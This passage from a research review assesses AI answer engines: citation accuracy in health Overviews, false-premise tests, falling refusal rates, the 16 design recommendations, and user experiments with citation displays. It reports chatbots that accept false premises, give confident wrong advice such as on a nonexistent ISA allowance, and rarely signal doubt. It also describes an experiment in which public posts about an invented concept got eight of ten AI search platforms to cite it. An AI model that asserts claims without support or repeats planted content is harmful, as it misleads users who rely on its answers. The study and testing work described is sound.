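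The share of Overviews found to contain an error depended on how specific the marking criteria were. Where the scheme had a general criterion about factual errors, 93% of the Overviews passed. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews made at least one such claim, and so did 28% of those that had passed the general check. Markers apparently find far more mistakes when told what to look for, which is a good reason to mark answers against an expert's list of specific errors.

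Agnoli and colleagues then compared accuracy with support and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Errors by the two automatic judges would hide a weak relationship, but a strong one should have been visible with more than 3,000 Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer mainly from its training and look for matching pages afterwards, but they can't test this because they had no answers from the same model without search.

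On this evidence, good citations don't show that an answer is more likely to be right, which is a problem for anyone who uses citation scores to choose an engine.

### Questions that should not get a straight answer

Ten of the Salesforce participants complained that the engines answered when they had no basis for an answer. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered.

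Refusals have since become rarer. In the EBU study, the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions on news topics in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU report.

Fewer refusals can be a good sign, because an engine with web search can answer more questions. In the BBC's tests, the answers had fewer significant problems in the round with fewer refusals. To test whether an engine refuses when it should, an auditor has to ask questions that have no good answer.

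Suzgun and colleagues tested newer engines by changing one fact in each of a set of real news questions. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", although the article's figure, 53%, came from a different organisation. The answer options included 53%, as a trap, and one for insufficient information.

The four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than the 17% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

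Trap questions like these are trickier than most real questions, and the test used only 100 per chatbot, all in English. But Which? found the same failure with an ordinary mistake. It asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free British savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the mistake, and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

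The companies have released newer models since February 2026, so GPT-5's 19% figure may no longer describe any product in use. This test would be worth repeating first, because it takes few resources and the results varied so much between chatbots.

### Citing a concept that doesn't exist

An engine can also accurately cite a source whose content is made up. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept with no presence on the web and published posts about it from ordinary accounts on public websites. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search platforms had cited the posts. The ten were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese products.

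The team had first collected 17,211 citations to find out which websites each platform preferred. On the platform with the most concentrated citations, 20 sites received 71% of them. The team tried 22 of the popular sites and found that 15 made it fairly easy both to open an account and to post.

The choice of site mattered more than the amount of text. In tests on other obscure topics, a single article on a preferred site had more effect than over 20 similar posts elsewhere, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts was still uncited after a week. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote a fake research topic. The service published 13 posts on five sites, and one platform cited one of them within an hour.

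No other sources covered the made-up concept, so a platform could either cite the posts or report that it had found nothing reliable. The experiment shows that most of the platforms would present a subject as real based only on posts from a few unknown accounts. It doesn't show that someone could get them to contradict a well-documented fact this way, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

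The AEE would probably give such an answer excellent marks, because none of its measures considers the quality of a source.

### Which failures have changed

The table compares the main complaints from the 2024 sessions with the newer tests. "Unclear" means these tests don't settle the matter.

| Failure | Newer evidence | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few sources | AI Overviews cite about eight pages on average | Improved |
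| Misattribution | About 43% of cited statements in health Overviews lack support from the cited page | Persists |
| Missing citations | 21% of all statements in health Overviews are uncited factual claims | Persists |
| Too little detail | Health Overviews earn 22% of the points for completeness | Persists |
| Untrustworthy sources | Eight of ten platforms cited posts about a made-up concept | Persists |
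| Western context assumed | Chatbots do worst on Hindi news and often answer from English pages | Persists |
| Answers where no information exists | Refusals fell to 0.5% in 2025, and false premises misled all four chatbots tested in 2026 | Persists, perhaps worse |
| Overconfident language | Journalists still complained of it in 2025 | Unclear for 2026 |
| One-sided answers | No comparable measurement | Unclear |
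| Uncited or duplicate sources, lack of user control | Not measured | Unclear |

The number of sources is the clearest improvement. Perplexity listed three to five sources per answer in 2024, while Liu and colleagues counted about ten citations per question. Some of these may be repeats, but Perplexity cited 647 different sites over 120 questions (a total implied by their figures), so it averaged at least five sites per question. These counts don't establish whether the extra pages add independent evidence.

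Unsupported statements may have become less common too. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 11%, well below the 23% to 32% for the 2024 engines on the most similar measure. But they tested a Google product that was not in the 2024 audit, used simpler searches, counted different units, and relied on a different judge. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

AI Overviews choose better sources than an average result on Google's first page, but no better than the top few results, which are the ones people mostly read. Xu and colleagues found that the Overviews cite more credible sites than the rest of the first page. When they compared the Overviews with only the top five results, the advantage disappeared, and the top three results were slightly more credible than the pages the Overviews cited. This largely agrees with Agnoli and colleagues, who compared the Overviews only with the top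 five results and found that the Overviews cite slightly worse pages.

Missing citations are especially worrying because they were most common where they could do the most harm. About 9% of the health Overviews cited nothing, but the figure was 18% for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies. Much of that came from very long questions, and the pattern was weaker in shorter ones.

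The completeness score also needs a caveat. An Overview was bound to lose points because the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers, which are longer. But the 21 participants complained about roughly this kind of incompleteness, and a patient who reads only the summary misses whatever it leaves out.

On Hindi questions, the six chatbots averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent every query from servers in the United States, so location may partly explain these results. Location may also have affected the results of the Salesforce sessions.

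The largest gap in the evidence is whether newer engines still give one-sided answers. In the BBC's comparison, the share of answers that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, but an answer can label every opinion correctly and still give only one side. The false-premise test offers indirect evidence, because a chatbot that accepts a wrong fact in a question may well accept a slanted question too. Testing for one-sidedness directly would still require asking a question such as "Why should zoos exist?" and counting the arguments on each side.

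The AEE's 168 debate questions would be suitable for testing whether newer engines still fail. A proper rerun would put all of them to the current products and have one judge label both the new answers and the 2024 answers, if the team still has them. DeepTRACE didn't do this, because it reused the 2024 scores for the older engines.

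## Correcting the failures: the sixteen design recommendations

Venkit and colleagues turned the participants' complaints into 16 design recommendations, again four for each part of the engine. They didn't build an engine that follows them or show one to the participants, so the study provides no evidence that the recommendations would work.

The table shows the failure the team paired with each recommendation. The last column gives a better match where the recommendation's full definition, in the papers' appendix, deals with a different failure.

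| Part | Recommendation | Failure the team paired it with | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Give balanced answers to leading questions | One-sided answers | – |
| Answer text | Support claims with objective details, such as figures | Overconfident language | Too little detail |
| Answer text | Cut filler | Simplistic writing | – |
| Answer text | Reflect on thoroughness | Too little detail | No explanation of why the engine chose its sources |
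| Citations | Remove or flag statements that no source supports | Missing citations | – |
| Citations | Double-check for misattribution | Misattribution | – |
| Citations | Cite all relevant sources for a claim | No explanation of why the engine chose its sources | Too few sources |
| Citations | List only the sources that the answer uses | Uncited sources | – |
| Sources | Give priority to expert sources | Untrustworthy kinds of source | – |
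| Sources | Retrieve and use only necessary sources | Duplicate content | – |
| Sources | Distinguish sourced text from the model's own | Uncited sources | Missing citations |
| Sources | Show what type each source is | Too few sources | Untrustworthy kinds of source |
| Interface | Let users give feedback on the sources and text | No way to select or filter sources | – |
| Interface | Make citations interactive, for example on hover | Unfamiliar citation format | – |
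| Interface | Place citations next to what they support | Extra work to check answers | – |
| Interface | Decline when there isn't enough information | No human input, so the engine guesses the context | Forced answers where no information exists |

"Reflect on thoroughness" is the most misleading title, because the recommendation is for engines to explain to users why they used each source. Going by their definitions, the recommendations don't address three of the 16 failures: overconfident language, selective use of sources, and engines guessing the context.

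The recommendation about placing citations is also muddled. Venkit and colleagues point out that a citation at the end of a sentence may cover only part of it, but they call for "paragraph-level" citations, which would make that problem worse.

### Changing how the engine works

To prevent misattribution, Venkit and colleagues want engines to check each citation against the full source and show readers which part of it contains the information. After the engine writes an answer, a checker could read each cited page and assess whether it supports the statement. If the page didn't support it, the engine would try the other pages it had retrieved before searching again or dropping the statement. Trying the other pages could fix many errors, since the 2024 engines often had a suitable page but cited a different one.

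The amount of checking seems manageable for short answers. By the 2024 averages, a Perplexity answer had about nine citations to check, or 64 pairs if the checker compared every statement with every source. A GPT-5 deep research report, by contrast, has about 200 citations.

The checker needs to read the full page because a fragment can support a statement that the rest of the page undermines. If a page lists the benefits of a diet and then explains that the evidence is weak, a checker that sees only the list will approve the citation. This recommendation comes closest to addressing selective use of sources, although the checker would also need instructions to look for what the answer leaves out. If an engine used the same model as the benchmark's judge, its scores would improve even where both made the same mistake, so an auditor would need a different judge.

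Venkit and colleagues suggest using colour coding or disclaimers to mark text that comes from the model's training. But an engine normally has no record of where a sentence came from. It can only check afterwards whether any retrieved page supports the sentence, and a sentence from the model's memory may happen to match a page. The label "no source found" would therefore be more accurate than "from the model's memory", and it is probably more useful to a reader deciding what to check.

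The recommendation on expert sources is that authority should take precedence over position in the search results. The team gives the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as an example of an authoritative source for COVID-19 news. An engine could reorder the retrieved pages by authority before the model reads them. This would help when an answer depends on one weak article, and would make it harder to get an invented concept cited.

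Ranking expert sources first works less well when there is no neutral authority. A zoo association, for example, knows a lot about zoos but also wants them to stay open. Expert sources can also be hard to access. Venkit and colleagues note that engines often avoid subscription content, although Perplexity sometimes retrieved it. If an engine ranks a journal article first but can read only the abstract, a good free summary might serve the user better.

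Participants suggested that answer engines ask clarifying questions, but the 16 recommendations don't include this. A sensible rule would be to ask only when the likely readings of a question lead to different answers, as with the question about universal health care, where the answer depends on the country. The engine could also state its assumption in the first line and let the user correct it, which takes almost no time when the guess is right. Stating the assumption would also address much of the complaint about Western context.

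Declining to answer is hard because a search for the team's invented "theorem of Law dispersion" will still return pages about law or dispersion. The engine has to check whether any of them mentions such a theorem. If none does, it should report that it found no such theorem, not that none exists, since the search might also miss a new or obscure result.

An engine that declines too readily is also annoying. Suppose 2% of questions have no answer, and an engine recognizes 90% of these but also wrongly declines 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it would rightly decline 18 and wrongly decline 49. So companies have a reason to make engines answer when in doubt, even if that is bad for the few users who ask about a theorem that doesn't exist.

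### Recommendations that conflict

Venkit and colleagues don't discuss what an engine should do when two recommendations conflict. Some conflicts are mild. For example, an engine can both add detail and cut filler by replacing generalities with figures, as the participants wanted. Background and caveats are more difficult because an expert may consider them filler and a newcomer may need them.

Citing every relevant source for a claim conflicts more seriously with using only necessary sources. If three independent pages support a statement, the first recommendation calls for citing all three and the second for using only one. An engine can avoid this conflict by accurately paraphrasing a single web page and citing it after every sentence. Participants complained about this kind of answer, but it would get a perfect score on all five of the benchmark's measures of sources and citations, because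 its only source is necessary, every citation is accurate, and no supporting source goes uncited.

It would be better to remove copies and keep independent sources, even if the answer doesn't strictly need them all.

Listing only the sources that the answer uses has a similar drawback, because an engine can comply by hiding the pages it ignored. The Perplexity user who spotted a more reliable article among the uncited sources would not have seen it on such a list. Putting unused pages under a separate heading, such as "Also found", would keep them visible without implying that the answer used them.

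Balance can conflict with answering the question as asked. For "Why should zoos exist?", an engine could give the reasons in favour and then add a sentence or two on the main objections. That would annoy few people and pass the benchmark's test. The conflict is sharper when experts largely agree but the public doesn't. If someone asks why parents should not vaccinate their children, giving both sides equal space would go against the recommendation to put expert sources first, and I'd side with the experts.

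### Features in existing products

Hover previews of references are now common. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, in the first week of July 2025. All nine put references inside the text, seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one, and six had a sidebar for references.

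Three of the nine supported what Ouyang and Narechania call highlighting, but this feature let users select text to cite or quote, rather than showing them which passage in a source supports a claim. Specialist research tools have come closer to doing that. Elicit, which extracts data from scientific papers, shows source passages that match its answer, according to *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Scite, a search tool for academic literature, labels citations as supporting or contrasting.

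The survey of nine systems did not cover source selection, clarifying questions or refusals, and its results are more than a year old. The broadcasters' tests suggest that assistants moved away from the recommendation on refusals, since they declined fewer questions in 2025 than in 2024.

People may not use references even when a system provides them. Ouyang and Narechania also asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of interaction with references, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample is tiny, but the students mostly ignored the references even though their task was to assess accuracy.

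### Experiments on hover previews and sidebars

The newer experiments changed what readers see without changing how an engine finds or checks its sources. They can therefore show whether a feature helps people catch errors, but not whether engines that follow the recommendations make fewer errors.

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 394 people researched a contested topic with a chatbot and wrote a short essay. Some saw no sources. The others got numbered citations with one of four displays: a preview on hover, a list that users had to open, a list below the answer, or a sidebar with each source next to its citation. People with hover previews clicked on sources least, an average of 0.32 times each, or about once in every 15 answers. Those who had to open the list clicked most, an average of 0.85 times each.

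In a second experiment, He and Liu (2026, *Seeing to Think?*) required all 372 participants to cite at least four sources. People with hover previews opened a source 1.2 times on average and spent 23 seconds reading, compared with 4.5 times and 69 seconds for people who had to open a list of sources. Hover previews were the only interface feature that the audit's participants had specifically praised, but they led to the fewest source visits in both experiments.

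Each preview showed the title, the website and a snippet of text, which may have been enough to rule out a poor source. But previews are unlikely to reveal when an answer uses a source selectively, because a snippet doesn't show the rest of the page.

He and Liu conclude that the sidebar, by contrast, helped people think critically when the chatbot gave many citations. They estimate that with more than about 18 citations, essays from the sidebar group scored better overall than essays from people who had to open the list, and with fewer, they scored worse. The average was apparently about 27 per session, so the sidebar had a modest advantage. I wouldn't rely much on this result, because a language model scored the essays and He and Liu did not assign the number of citations at random, so people who saw many may have differed in other ways. None of the displays significantly changed how much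 people trusted the chatbot.

### Experiments on passages and explanations

Better evidence supports showing the relevant passage. Irons and colleagues had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

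| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the kinds of mistakes differed greatly. People with AI explanations accepted nearly every answer and missed most of the errors. People with passages caught the most errors but also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the three passages didn't always contain the evidence.

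The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. Participants were told, though, that a different AI would check the answer. A model that looked for errors would surely have done better. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about asking engines to explain their own choice of sources, since a fluent explanation can make a bad choice look reasonable. Irons and colleagues also excluded data from people who didn't consult the material, so we can't tell from the experiment whether passages would get more people to check.

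*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a system that answers questions using scientific papers. Philippe Laban, who co-wrote the audit, also worked on it. When a reader clicks on a cited sentence, the system splits the sentence into separate claims and, for each one, shows supporting and contradicting excerpts from all of the answer's sources. Another click opens the paper at the highlighted passage.

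Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this system and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. An outside grader, who didn't know which tool they had used, gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 when students had used this system and 2.9 when they had used the chatbot. The claims students rewrote after using this system were also more faithful to the evidence.

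This is the most promising remedy for selective use, because readers see the contradicting evidence without looking for it. But the sample was small. All participants had experience with academic papers and were told to review the evidence, whereas someone looking up a recipe may never click on the sentence.

### Experiments on signs of confidence

A warning that readers see without clicking would reach more of them. In the earlier experiment on choosing cars, highlighting a model's low-confidence figures in red improved decisions. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages and source labels on 5,151 American chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). The indicators had small effects on how people first perceived an answer, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Most users never learn that, so the first impression still matters.

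The researchers varied confidence and correctness separately, so some wrong answers were marked as high confidence. The experiment therefore tests how people react to a confidence indicator, not how much a reliable one would help. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.
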